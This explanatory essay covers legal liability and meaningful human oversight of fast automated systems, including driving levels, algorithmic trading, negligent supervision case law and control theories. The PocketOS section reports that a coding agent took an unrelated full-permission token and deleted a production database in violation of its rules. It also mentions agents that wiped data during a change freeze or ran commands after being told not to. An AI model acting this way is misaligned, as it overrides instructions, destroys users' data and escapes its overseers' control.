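# Deployer liability and human supervision of automated systems: can people oversee machines that act faster than they do?

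## Who deploys, who supervises and how fast the machines act

Deployer liability is the legal responsibility that people and organisations bear when an automated system they have put into use causes harm. A bank that uses software to trade shares is a deployer, as is a taxi company that runs driverless cars. Most of the law that applies to deployers is older than computers. In many countries, a person who carelessly injures someone must compensate them, and taking care with a dangerous machine has usually included having someone watch it, ready to switch it off.

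Human supervision only helps if the person can act in time. Trading software can send and cancel orders faster than anyone can read them, and a car that steers itself at motorway speed may leave its driver only a second or two to spot a mistake. Some argue that a company that chooses to run such a machine accepts the risk and should be held responsible for failing to control it. Others reply that nobody is careless for failing to do the impossible. The dispute depends largely on what "supervising" means and whose job it was.

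### Developer, deployer and supervisor

A developer builds an automated system. A deployer uses the system in its own activity. A supervisor is the person whose job is to watch the system run and intervene when needed.

The EU's 2024 AI Act has similar terms for the first two. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online text, defines a "provider" as anyone who develops a system, or has one developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under their own name. A "deployer" is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. A private motorist on a weekend drive is therefore not a deployer under the Act. Negligence law has no such exception, and for its purposes the motorist is best thought of as both deployer and supervisor.

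A robotaxi company that writes its own driving software and runs its own fleet is both provider and deployer, because "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. *Obligations on deployers*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing, notes that a deployer can also take on a provider's duties for a high-risk system if it meets certain criteria in the Act. Buying software from another company does not necessarily transfer responsibility to the seller. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's financial markets regulator, treats an investment firm that trades with a third party's algorithm as solely responsible for complying with the trading rules.

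The supervisor is usually an employee of the deployer, but blame can fall on either. The European Commission's text of *Article 26* of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. These duties are not yet binding, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* lists starting dates of 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others. They will not apply to most trading desks even then, because AI-based algorithmic trading is not a high-risk use under the Act, as the law firm Linklaters notes in *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*. For a trading firm, Article 26 at most indicates what lawmakers think a supervisor needs.

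### Approving, watching and reviewing

A person can approve each of a machine's actions before it happens, watch the machine and interrupt it if necessary, or review its actions afterwards. Engineers call the approver a "human in the loop" and the watcher a "human on the loop". *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses the terms roughly this way and adds "human out of the loop" for systems that run without human input or intervention.

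The terms for human supervision are used inconsistently. An EU expert group's ethics guidelines, which the law firm Kramer Levin summarises in *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, define a human in the loop by the ability to intervene in every decision cycle. That is weaker than approving every decision, yet the group still thought it often impossible or undesirable. The group's human on the loop can help design the system as well as monitor it. Anyone who reads that a product has "a human in the loop" should probably ask what that person does.

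Speed matters differently in each position. When a person must approve each action, the machine can work at any speed because nothing happens until that person says yes, but its owner loses most of the speed they paid for. Someone who watches the machine as it runs has to step in before a fault does harm. A reviewer sees the mistake only after it has happened, which is tolerable when someone can undo it. Verfassungsblog (2025), a blog on constitutional law, gives the example of online platforms, where software may make the first decision about a post and EU law brings in qualified staff only afterwards. Late review is more tolerable there than after a car crash, because the platform can restore a deleted post.

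Whether an approver has more control than a watcher depends on what the approver can do. Chiodo and colleagues model the person as an oracle, an outside source that a program consults partway through a calculation, and ask whether the person's answer can change the result. If a route planner offers one route to take or leave, the driver can only stop the process, which the researchers class as "trivial monitoring". Choosing among several finished routes is an "endpoint action". In an "involved interaction", the driver and the program go back and forth, and the program might end up suggesting the train. By this measure, a clerk who clicks "approve" a thousand times a day, with "reject" as the only other option, has no more influence over the content of the decisions than someone holding a stop button.

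The stop button can be crucial for safety, as the researchers acknowledge, so "trivial" understates its importance. When a machine is about to hurt someone, stopping it is often all that people want the supervisor to do.

Oversight is the wider term. It takes in all three positions, together with any limits that people set before the system runs.

### Where the driver may stop watching

Engineers have defined fairly carefully when a person must watch the road in a car with automated driving features. The usual reference is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from an engineers' association that sorts these features into six levels. The levels depend on who steers and controls speed, who watches the road and responds to it, and who responds when the system fails or leaves the conditions it was designed for. Each level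 describes the feature in use, not the car, so one car can pass through several levels in a single trip.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Gives warnings or momentary help at most | Drives |
| 1, driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving and supervises |
| 2, partial automation | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road, supervises and steps in at once |
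| 3, conditional automation | Does all the driving, within set conditions | Need not watch, but must take over on request |
| 4, high automation | Does all the driving and copes with its own failures, within set conditions | Rides as a passenger |
| 5, full automation | Does the same wherever a human driver could manage | Rides as a passenger |

The duty to watch the road ends between Level 2 and Level 3. Up to Level 2, SAE International (2021) tells drivers in a consumer chart, "You must constantly supervise these support features". The website Newly Possible gives a good rule of thumb in *Driving Automation Definitions*: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". Supervising means monitoring the feature, correcting its mistakes and doing whatever part of the driving it leaves undone. A driver who stops paying attention is neglecting this duty but is still the driver.

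At Level 3 the person in the driver's seat only has to be "receptive". SAE International compares this to noticing a fire alarm, which someone can do without having monitored it beforehand. A Level 3 user must respond when the system issues a request to intervene, and also to an obvious fault, such as a burst tyre that drags the car to one side. The user is not expected to notice that the glass has fallen out of a wing mirror. After the request, the system can keep driving for at least several seconds while the person gets ready.

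Drivers at Levels 1 and 2 get no such extra time. In one of the standard's examples, a Level 1 steering feature loses the use of a camera, displays a warning and switches itself off at the same moment, and the driver must take the wheel immediately. This is consistent on paper, because the drivers who get the least warning are also required never to look away. Whether real drivers can manage this, and how quickly they can take over, has to be tested in experiments.

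The Level 3 user is hard to classify, because they neither approve the car's actions nor watch them, but must still intervene. "On call" roughly describes this role. From Level 4 up, the user has no duty to intervene. The system brings the car to a safe stop by itself and may delay a passenger's request to switch it off. If a driverless car gets stuck, a person elsewhere may give it remote assistance, meaning advice or information, while the car continues to drive itself.

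SAE International's levels of driving automation do not determine who pays after a crash. The organization describes them as technical rather than legal, and the manufacturer decides which level a feature has. A court could still find that a person using a Level 3 feature should have looked at the road, or that the manufacturer should not have sold the feature as Level 3.

### Trading by algorithm

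Finance has no equivalent ladder, but it does have legal definitions. Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), defines *algorithmic trading* in its handbook as trading in which a computer decides some feature of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, or whether to place it at all, with little or no human intervention. The definition excludes software that only routes orders to an exchange.

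ESMA's reading of the EU's equivalent rule is that trading still involves "little or no human intervention" if an algorithm sets the price or quantity and a trader then clicks to authorise each order. A firm could not use that click to claim that its trading is not algorithmic. Software that only alerts a trader to an opportunity does not make the trading algorithmic, provided that no algorithm then handles the order. ESMA's view is consistent with the finding of Chiodo and colleagues about people who can only say yes or no. It also makes the rule very broad, since ESMA regards professional trading without algorithms as the exception nowadays.

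High-frequency trading is at the fast end of the range. The FCA's definition of a *high-frequency algorithmic trading technique* has three parts. The firm uses equipment intended to cut delays, for instance by placing its computers next to the exchange's own. Its system starts, routes or executes individual orders without human intervention. The system also sends many messages (orders, quotes or cancellations) during the day. In the United States, the Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading* (2016) found no universal legal definition at the time.

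Under the second part of the FCA's definition, trading is not high-frequency trading if a person approves each order. The law therefore recognises and permits a business in which nobody can approve each order, and people can supervise only by setting limits in advance, watching and reviewing.

### Negligence in outline

Negligence is the branch of tort law, the law of civil wrongs, that makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) describes the American version, which varies somewhat by state. The paper focuses mainly on developers but extends the theory to people who use AI systems carelessly. A claimant must prove that each of four elements is more likely than not.

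The first is duty, meaning that the defendant owed the claimant some care. Courts now read this broadly, as a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others, and defendants rarely dispute it.

Breach is conduct that falls short of the care a reasonable person would take. The test is objective, so a newly licensed teenager must meet the same standard as a professional racing driver. Following industry practice is not always a defence, because a whole industry can be behind on safety. But a reasonable person need not adopt every new technique as soon as it is published.

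Causation requires that the harm would not have happened without the careless conduct, and that the link between them is not too remote or unforeseeable. Choi doubts that developers can escape liability by arguing that the AI acted independently. Someone who releases a volatile system without proper controls likely remains responsible even if no one could have predicted the exact accident.

Last, a negligence claim requires actual harm. A driver who runs a red light without hitting anyone may be fined, but nobody has a negligence claim. Injury to a person or damage to property counts as harm. Courts often reject claims for purely financial loss, such as lost profits, though a minority allow them in limited circumstances. The victim of a car crash therefore has an obvious injury, but an investor who lost money to someone else's runaway algorithm may have no claim, however careless the firm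 was.

Speed matters most to breach and causation. Suppose a supervisor was asleep, but even an alert one could not have reacted in time. Sleeping was careless, but on the ordinary test it did not cause the harm. The claimant then needs to find some earlier carelessness, perhaps in the decision to run the system without automatic limits. Choi discusses the same difficulty for claims against developers, where the hard cases include those in which the defendant says that extra safety measures would not have helped.

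### How the time scales compare

Whether a person can step in depends on the time budget, which runs from the first sign of a fault to the moment when harm can no longer be prevented. This is different from the speed of the machine. A trading program may need only a millisecond per order and yet lose money so gradually that a trader has half an hour to notice. A car is slower, but at 100 kilometres an hour it covers about 28 metres every second, and if it drifts towards a barrier, the time budget may run out before the driver's foot reaches the brake.

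Still, the raw speeds show where a person has no chance of catching an individual action. A system that executes one trade per millisecond completes a couple of hundred before a trader who has seen the first can press a key. The UK rule *High frequency algorithmic trading technique* sets the threshold for a high message rate at an average of two per second in a single financial instrument. A person could just about read messages at that pace, for one instrument, for a while. The figures for human reaction and braking in the table below are orders of magnitude, suitable only for rough comparison.

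| Event | Time scale |
|---|---|
| A person presses a button when a light comes on | A few tenths of a second |
| A driver sees a hazard and starts to brake | About a second, longer if it is a surprise |
| A Level 3 car keeps driving after a request to intervene | At least several seconds, according to SAE International |
| A trading firm sends messages at the UK floor for a "high" rate | One every half second on average, in one instrument |
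| High-frequency systems execute a trade | Microseconds to milliseconds, according to the Congressional Research Service |

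## Negligent supervision and what a claimant must prove

American tort law does not usually require anyone to control another person, so someone who watches a drunk stranger drive off is not liable to the people the stranger hits. Negligent supervision is an exception that mostly concerns employers. The claimant argues that the employer's own carelessness in overseeing a worker caused the harm. Courts developed the claim in cases about people, such as violent cashiers and dishonest lawyers. It fits software awkwardly, but a claimant suing a deployer may not need it.

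### The rule in the Restatements

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, publishes summaries of American case law called Restatements. They are not statutes, so each state's courts choose whether to follow them, and courts in different states have chosen differently on supervision.

Section 317 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts (1965) is the narrowest version. It applies to an employee acting outside the scope of employment, which roughly means doing something other than the job. The employer must take reasonable care to stop that employee from harming others on purpose or exposing them to an unreasonable risk of bodily harm. The duty arises only if the employee is using the employer's property, or is on the employer's premises or somewhere they may enter only because of the job. It also requires that the employer has reason to know it can control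 the employee, and that it knows or should know that control is necessary and possible.

A principal is a person or company on whose behalf someone else, the agent, acts. Under section 7.05 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), a principal who conducts an activity through an agent is liable for harm that results from the principal's negligence in selecting, training, retaining, supervising or otherwise controlling the agent. The section has no condition about premises or property.

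Under section 41 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts (2012), a person in a "special relationship" with someone else owes third parties reasonable care regarding risks the other person poses within the scope of that relationship. Employment counts if the job makes it easier for the employee to cause the harm. A comment to the section allows a court to find that there is no duty for reasons of principle or policy.

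Texas judges have emphasised that last point. *Pagayon v. Exxon Mobil Corporation*, decided by the Supreme Court of Texas in 2017, concerned a cashier at a Houston convenience store who had quarrelled with a younger colleague. The cashier shouted threats at the colleague and about an hour later got into a fistfight with the colleague's father, who died in hospital 23 days afterwards. A jury awarded the family nearly $2 million and assigned 75 per cent of the responsibility to Exxon, which owned the store. The Supreme Court threw out the verdict. It declined to adopt section 317 because knowing that an employee needs controlling is necessary for a duty but not enough to create one. Judges must first weigh the risk, foreseeability and likelihood of injury against the burden on the employer, the consequences of imposing that burden and the social value of the employer's conduct. To prevent a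 fight like this one, an employer would have had to investigate almost every staff complaint.

Utah's Supreme Court, by contrast, expressly adopted section 317, according to the American Law Institute's digest of cases. A claimant's chances therefore depend a good deal on where the harm happened.

### The elements one by one

*Camden-Clark Memorial Hospital Corporation v. Marietta Area Healthcare, Inc.* (2025) gives the clearest recent list of elements. In that dispute between two hospital groups, a federal judge asked the Supreme Court of Appeals of West Virginia, the state's highest court, what state law required. The court answered that a claimant must prove the usual four elements of negligence (duty, breach, causation and damages) and that the employee committed a tort.

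Whether there is a duty to supervise depends on the facts. The West Virginia judges borrowed their factors from an Illinois case: the work, the people doing it, the size and type of business, and its clientele. For example, a nursery has to watch its staff more closely than a warehouse does. The harm must also be foreseeable, although foreseeability alone does not create a duty.

Most cases depend on what the employer knew or should have known. The claimant must show that the employer had reason to regard the worker as dangerous or "otherwise incompetent", a phrase the West Virginia judges quote from a District of Columbia case. In *Keller v. Koca* (2005), the Colorado Supreme Court looked for a connection between the dangerous tendencies the employer knew of and the harm that followed. For example, knowing that a bookkeeper drives badly does not put an employer on notice that the bookkeeper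 might steal.

The West Virginia judges illustrate "should have known" with an Arkansas case about a lawyer who drew clients into an adoption scam. The lawyer's employer did not know about the lies told to these particular clients, but she knew of earlier complaints, knew that the lawyer had used clients' money for purposes other than the intended ones, and knew that the ledgers did not match what clients said they had paid. There was also evidence that she knew of another woman who had paid $4,000 towards an adoption and then could not reach the lawyer. This was enough to show that she should have known, because an employer does not need to foresee the exact wrong if there are warnings of something similar.

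To prove breach, the claimant has to identify what a reasonable employer would have done differently. In a decision on the Vermont Judiciary's website, the court rejected a claim by a man named Blair, who argued that the employer should have had other rules but didn't explain what was wrong with the existing ones. The court found that this amounted to treating the employee's misconduct as proof of bad supervision. A claimant suing over software would be making the same argument if they cited only the program's harmful behavior as proof that nobody supervised it properly.

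To prove causation, the claimant must show that better supervision would probably have prevented the worker's wrongful act and that the act caused the injury. The first is usually harder to prove, because the claimant has to describe supervision that never took place and show that it would have worked.

The West Virginia judges held that the employee's tort can be reckless or intentional as well as negligent, and found no state that limits the claim to negligent employees. But they require the employee to have committed some tort, as do courts in Iowa and Vermont. This requirement is seldom controversial when the employee is human, because assaulting or defrauding someone is obviously a tort.

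### Five claims from one accident

Lawyers often plead negligent supervision alongside several similar claims. Suppose a bakery's driver hits a cyclist with the bakery's van.

| Claim | What the cyclist would try to show | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Vicarious liability | The driver carelessly ran a red light during a delivery | The bakery, even if it did nothing wrong |
| Negligent supervision | Customers had complained that the driver texted at the wheel, and the bakery ignored them | The bakery |
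| Negligent hiring | The bakery never checked the driver's record, which included two driving bans | The bakery |
| Negligent entrustment | The bakery handed over the keys that morning although the driver smelled of alcohol | The bakery |
| Product liability | The brakes failed because of a defect in the van | The van's manufacturer or seller |

Open Casebook's *Restatement (Second) of Agency on Respondeat Superior* explains that vicarious liability depends on the relationship between the defendant and the person who did the harm, whether or not the defendant breached any duty. The cyclist needs to prove only that the driver was careless and was at work. The other claims against the bakery concern its own conduct. Hiring and supervision claims concern mistakes it made before and after it took the driver on, and entrustment concerns its decision to give a dangerous thing to someone who should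 not have had it.

The boundary between negligent supervision and negligent entrustment is not very firm. In *Lane v. Messer*, a Utah case, a Honeywell employee injured someone with a company vehicle, and the injured person argued that Honeywell should have enforced its ban on personal use. One judge analysed this as negligent entrustment. Justice Zimmerman reached the same result but thought it simpler to treat the case as a failure to control an employee under section 317.

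Vicarious liability often makes a supervision claim redundant. If the driver was on a delivery, the bakery pays regardless of how well it supervised. The West Virginia judges recalled an earlier case in which they could not see the purpose of a supervision claim, since the hospital had already accepted that it would pay for its nurse's negligence. The lawyer Cagan (2025) reports in *Win for Employers* that Florida has made this a rule, so a claimant there can sue an employer for negligent supervision only if the employee was acting outside the scope of employment.

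So negligent supervision mostly fills a gap behind vicarious liability. Software changes the picture, because vicarious liability may not be available at all.

### When the worker is a program

A program cannot own property, owe a duty or appear in court, so it cannot commit a tort. If a judge applied the West Virginia list literally to a company that failed to oversee its software, the claim would fail at the last element, however reckless the company had been.

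Agency law has a similar problem. Under the definition in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), the principal must assent to having the agent act for it, and the agent must assent to doing so under the principal's control. Software cannot assent. Under comment e to section 1.04, a computer program therefore cannot be a principal or an agent and is an instrument of the person who uses it. Kleinberger (2011), a textbook on agency, also rules out machines and programs. Taken literally, section 7.05 then does not apply to AI systems that a company calls "agents".

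In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) accept that programs are not the responsible actors. They compare programs to human agents because a program acts on someone's behalf and creates risks for other people. Since programs have no intentions, they argue that the law should apply objective standards to the people and organisations behind them. A principal who carelessly trains or supervises a human agent is liable for the harm that follows. Ayres and Balkin argue that a person who negligently employs a badly trained or badly regulated program should likewise be liable for what it does.

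Their best argument is that if the bakery replaces its driver with a self-driving van, it should not owe cyclists less care. This is hard to dispute, and it addresses the purpose of the underlying-tort element, which is to ensure that the claimant suffered a real wrong and not just bad luck. A court could ask instead whether a person who did what the program did would have committed a tort.

But this is a proposal for what the law should be, and Ayres and Balkin recognise that the comparison has limits. When they discuss chatbots that attribute invented crimes to real people, they compare the chatbot to a badly designed product and reject the comparison with a careless journalist.

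Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue that AI agents are fundamentally software and that the law should not try to manage them like staff. They use agency law to identify problems, such as an agent exceeding its authority, and look to engineering for solutions. A programming interface that refuses an unauthorised request works better on a program than the threat of dismissal. Kolt (2026) takes agency law more seriously as a guide, but warns that monitoring, incentives and enforcement may not work on systems that operate at great speed and scale.

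Claimants have a simpler route. If a program is an instrument, a company that uses it carelessly is in the same position as one that uses a crane carelessly, so the claimant need not show that the program itself committed a tort. The claimant relies on the ordinary duty of care and identifies the deployer's own mistakes, such as choosing an unsuitable program, giving it too much access, ignoring warnings or leaving it unwatched. Choi's account of careless AI users is similar.

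This route also avoids the rule that defeated the family's claim in Texas, where Exxon won because people generally have no duty to control other people. A deployer will struggle to use that defence for a program it chose, configured and switched on, because running the program is the deployer's own conduct. The comment that programs cannot be agents therefore helps claimants at least as much as it hurts them.

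When the law treats software as a tool, a claimant must prove that the deployer was careless, unless a court extends vicarious liability by analogy or finds some form of strict liability. If a human employee had done the same damage at work, the employer would have had to pay without that proof.

The old supervision cases still help decide what counts as careless. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, apply them to agents built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They treat a bad choice of agent as negligent selection. If the agent hands parts of the job to other agents, they think a claim over those choices is more likely to be for negligent supervision. How much supervision is reasonable depends on the stakes. In their example, an agent that designs a public library, picks the materials and orders them needs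 more supervision than one that books a holiday.

The knowledge element needs the most adjustment. With an employee, the question is usually what that person had done before. Thousands of companies may run the same program, so a failure at one can put the others on notice, which makes it easier to show that a deployer should have known of the risk. But a program's clean record should be less reassuring to a deployer than an employee's would be, because, as Gabison and Xian point out, language models can behave differently when an instruction is repeated or rephrased.

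### Moffatt and Mobley

Two well-known cases on automated systems come up often in this debate. Neither was a negligent supervision case.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation by its chatbot. Jake Moffatt was booking flights after a grandmother's death, and the chatbot said that Moffatt could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Another page of the website correctly stated that the fare could not be claimed after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said, which the tribunal took to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this idea, finding that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot's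 information was accurate. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

This is an example of the tool theory, though from outside the United States. The tribunal did not need to find that the chatbot had committed a tort or was the airline's agent. But it did not decide how an airline should supervise a chatbot, and it heard nothing about how this one worked. Its decisions do not bind courts. Desai and Riedl mention the episode only in a footnote, as a case of software promising a price that a company did not want to offer. Negligent misrepresentation is also a special case, because it can cover purely financial losses.

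In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley had applied unsuccessfully for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's recruitment software, and alleged that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed much of the case to proceed. The judge accepted that Workday might be an "agent" of the employers under federal discrimination statutes, because they had allegedly given it the job of screening and rejecting applicants.

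The agent in that ruling is the company Workday, not its software. The judge was interpreting the word "agent" in particular statutes, at a stage when courts assume the claimant's allegations are true. The ruling did not establish that the tools discriminated, and it did not concern negligence. But it suggests that a vendor whose software makes decisions for its customers may share liability with them, which is a problem for vendors who respond to lawsuits by describing their products as mere tools.

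### English law

England has no separate tort of negligent supervision. A claimant sues in ordinary negligence and has to overcome the general rule that people need not control others. The leading exception is *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970). Three officers were in charge of boys from a youth detention centre on an island. The officers allegedly went to bed, and the boys took a yacht and damaged another. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could owe a duty to the damaged yacht's owners, because the officers had control of the boys and could foresee what they might do if left alone.

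English judges do not list the worker's tort as a fifth element, so the underlying-tort problem hardly arises. But vicarious liability still requires a wrong by a person in a relationship like employment, and English courts are generally strict about purely financial losses. A claimant in London would probably make much the same tool argument as one in Charleston.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, a small company, makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted its production database, the live copy that all those customers relied on. The best first-hand account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day.

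The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in a test environment when it hit a problem with login credentials. It searched for an access token, a kind of digital key, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it also worked for almost everything else at Railway, the company hosting the data. The agent used it to delete a storage volume in nine seconds, apparently to fix the credentials problem. The volume held the live data, and the backups Crane was relying on were stored with it.

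On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the customers at their counters. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, according to the company's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

Suppose one of the rental firms sued PocketOS for negligence. PocketOS would be a sympathetic defendant, since it was the victim as well as the deployer, but the firm would still have a fair case on knowledge. Nine months earlier, an agent from the coding company Replit had wiped live data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a freeze meant to prevent any changes (Fortune, 2025). Crane's post also lists several earlier failures of Cursor itself, including one in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN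 ANYTHING" and the agent ran more commands. Crane cites these against Cursor, but they would also help a claimant against PocketOS. Under the Colorado test, the connection is very close, because the known danger was that coding agents delete things against instructions.

PocketOS would reply that it had been careful. It was using what Crane calls the industry's flagship model, it had written explicit safety rules for the project, and Railway had not warned it how powerful the token was. All of this counts in its favour, but the rules were only text for the model to follow. Crane concedes that such prompts are "advisory, not enforcing", and by April 2026 a reasonable deployer probably should have known that.

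The claimant would then have to name the missing precautions, which Blair failed to do in Vermont. PocketOS could have kept the token where the agent could not reach it, and kept a recent copy of its data with another company. It might also have used a token with fewer permissions, but accounts conflict on whether one was available. Crane says every Railway token had full permissions, while Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed but the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. The lack of a separate backup is the claimant's strongest point, because PocketOS could have kept one regardless of what Railway or the agent did.

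It also helps with causation. Crane does not say whether anyone was watching the agent, but a watcher would have had seconds at most to intervene and could not have stopped the deletion once the request had gone through. Railway's dashboard gave people 48 hours to undo the same deletion, while the programming interface the agent used carried it out immediately. (Railway has since extended the 48 hours to both.) PocketOS could therefore argue that live supervision would have been useless. A recent backup stored elsewhere would have protected the data however fast the agent acted. Railway's design also contributed to the loss, and a jury might divide responsibility, as the Texas jury did.

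The agent's "confession" adds little to the case. When Crane asked for an explanation, the model listed the rules it had broken. A language model can generate a plausible explanation without reliable access to the causes of its earlier output, and in any case the legal question is what PocketOS knew. The list is useful mainly as a record of the instructions in place.

The harm is the weakest part of the claim. Nobody was injured, and Railway recovered the data, so the rental firms lost working time, bookings and perhaps some customers. Many courts would class these as purely financial losses and dismiss a negligence claim without considering how well PocketOS had supervised the agent. The firms would do better to sue under their contracts, if the terms allow it. If the same agent had wiped a hospital's medication records and a patient had died, the loss would not be purely financial, and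 the argument would be about the token, the backup and whether anyone should have been watching.

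## What makes human oversight meaningful

If PocketOS had assigned a second employee to watch the coding agent, the company would nominally have had human oversight, but the agent would still have deleted the database in nine seconds. Philosophers, psychologists and lawyers have tried to work out what else must be true of the person, the machine and the job for oversight to be meaningful.

Some of this work began with weapons that choose their own targets. Many governments and campaigners agreed that such weapons should stay under "meaningful human control" but had no detailed account of what the phrase meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offered one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* and began applying it to self-driving cars.

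### Tracking and tracing

Their first condition is tracking. The machine must respond, "demonstrably and verifiably", to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, however many layers of software lie between the person and the result. Good results are not enough, because the machine's behaviour must also be such that it would change in the right way if the facts were different. One of their examples is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It got the answers right, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A supervisor who saw only the correct answers would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

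The reasons need not be the supervisor's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think a self-driving car should follow all the traffic rules set by public authorities and some of the unwritten ones, but not necessarily its driver's personal interpretation of them. A deployer can also meet the condition by changing the surroundings, for example by using a separate lane to keep cyclists apart from a vehicle that cannot deal with them safely.

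Tracking does not guarantee good behaviour. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack controls it, which is why the commander is to blame.

The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the machine to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it might have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Philosophers often explain tracing with the example of a drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car when it crashes but is responsible for having chosen to drink before driving.

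One person must understand both what the system can do and their own responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case where nobody meets this condition, because the programmers know a weapon's limits but think the army is responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same could easily happen between a software vendor and a taxi company that believes the vendor's marketing.

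A later group turned tracing into a score. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, describe an "evaluation cascade" that rates each person on a six-point scale for four things: operational control, involvement, ability to understand and use the system, and understanding of their moral responsibility for it. The evaluator takes the best score that anyone achieves on each, and the lowest of those four best scores is the final mark:

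*final mark = min over the four aspects of (max over all people of their score)*

This scoring is lenient. If an engineer gets top marks for understanding the car and bottom marks for understanding their responsibility, and the driver gets the reverse, the car gets top marks on both even though neither person does. The 2018 account was meant to expose this gap, so anyone using the table should also look at each person's scores.

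Neither condition requires someone to watch the machine as it runs. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that people can be in control from a distance, in time as well as space. This helps with very fast machines, but a deployer who has hired a supervisor also needs to know whether that supervisor is effective.

### What the supervisor needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a supervisor is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

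The supervisor needs causal power, which is the ability to make a relevant difference to the machine or its effects. A broken stop button does not provide this. They also need epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the situation to recognise the risk and know what would reduce it, though this knowledge can be incomplete. They need self-control, which is the ability to choose any available course of action and carry it through. They may lack it if they are badly short of sleep, or if the job is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. Finally, they need fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk while giving suitable weight to other people's interests.

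On this account, a supervisor who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, and an effective supervisor must also have fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues caution against treating this as a legal definition. Negligence law differs because a defendant who did not know of a danger can still be liable if they should have known.

Employers have a lot of influence over whether the people overseeing a system have fitting intentions. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the data protection watchdog for EU institutions, gives the example of Robodebt, an Australian system that sent people notices to repay supposed welfare overpayments. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without a proper review, partly because internal policies and performance targets put the number of notices ahead of their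 accuracy. A claimant trying to show that a deployer supervised badly should probably ask for its performance targets as well as its training manual.

### The time condition

Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure as one of many things that can make oversight less effective. With only a few seconds, a supervisor may not understand a warning, and if the override is available for a split second, they may not manage to press it. For fast machines it helps to write this down as a separate condition:

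*t(detect) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(act) + t(take effect) ≤ time budget*

Suppose a robot arm starts moving towards a worker and will hit them in 4 seconds. The guard takes 1 second to notice, 0.5 to grasp what is happening, 0.3 to decide and 0.5 to reach the stop button, and the arm then takes 1.5 seconds to stop. The total is 3.8 seconds, so the worker is safe. If the guard had been looking at a clipboard and noticed half a second later, the total would have been 4.3 seconds and the arm would have hit the worker. Both totals include the arm's stopping time, so it should not also be subtracted from the 4 seconds available.

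The time people take at each stage varies, so a single figure is misleading. *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2024) cites research in which drivers of automated cars took between 2 and 26 seconds to take over. If a deployer sets the budget at the median, half of the interventions will be late. It is better to require that the total fit the budget with high probability, and that probability should rise with the harm at stake.

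Deployers can reduce the time a supervisor needs to intervene or increase the time available. An alarm speeds up detection, and practice can make understanding and deciding almost habitual. Running the machine more slowly gives the supervisor more time. However, a more sensitive alarm will usually produce more false alarms, and a slower machine brings in less revenue.

Researchers disagree somewhat about whether a reflex counts as oversight. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, borrowing an example from the weapons debate, say that someone who merely pushes a button when a light comes on is not in meaningful control. Sterz and colleagues say that a person who realises a factory robot is about to injure someone and hits the stop button has made a real decision. The two views are compatible because the person in the factory knows what the button is for and can see why it is needed. The person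 responding to the light does little more than press the button, and whoever decided when the light should come on has most of the control.

### Three supervisors

The table applies these conditions to a reviewer who approves everything, a guard who can stop a machine without understanding it, and an expert who understands it but has half a second to intervene.

| Condition | Reviewer | Guard | Expert |
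|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Yes, if rejections are allowed in practice | Yes, to stop the machine | Only if the control works almost at once |
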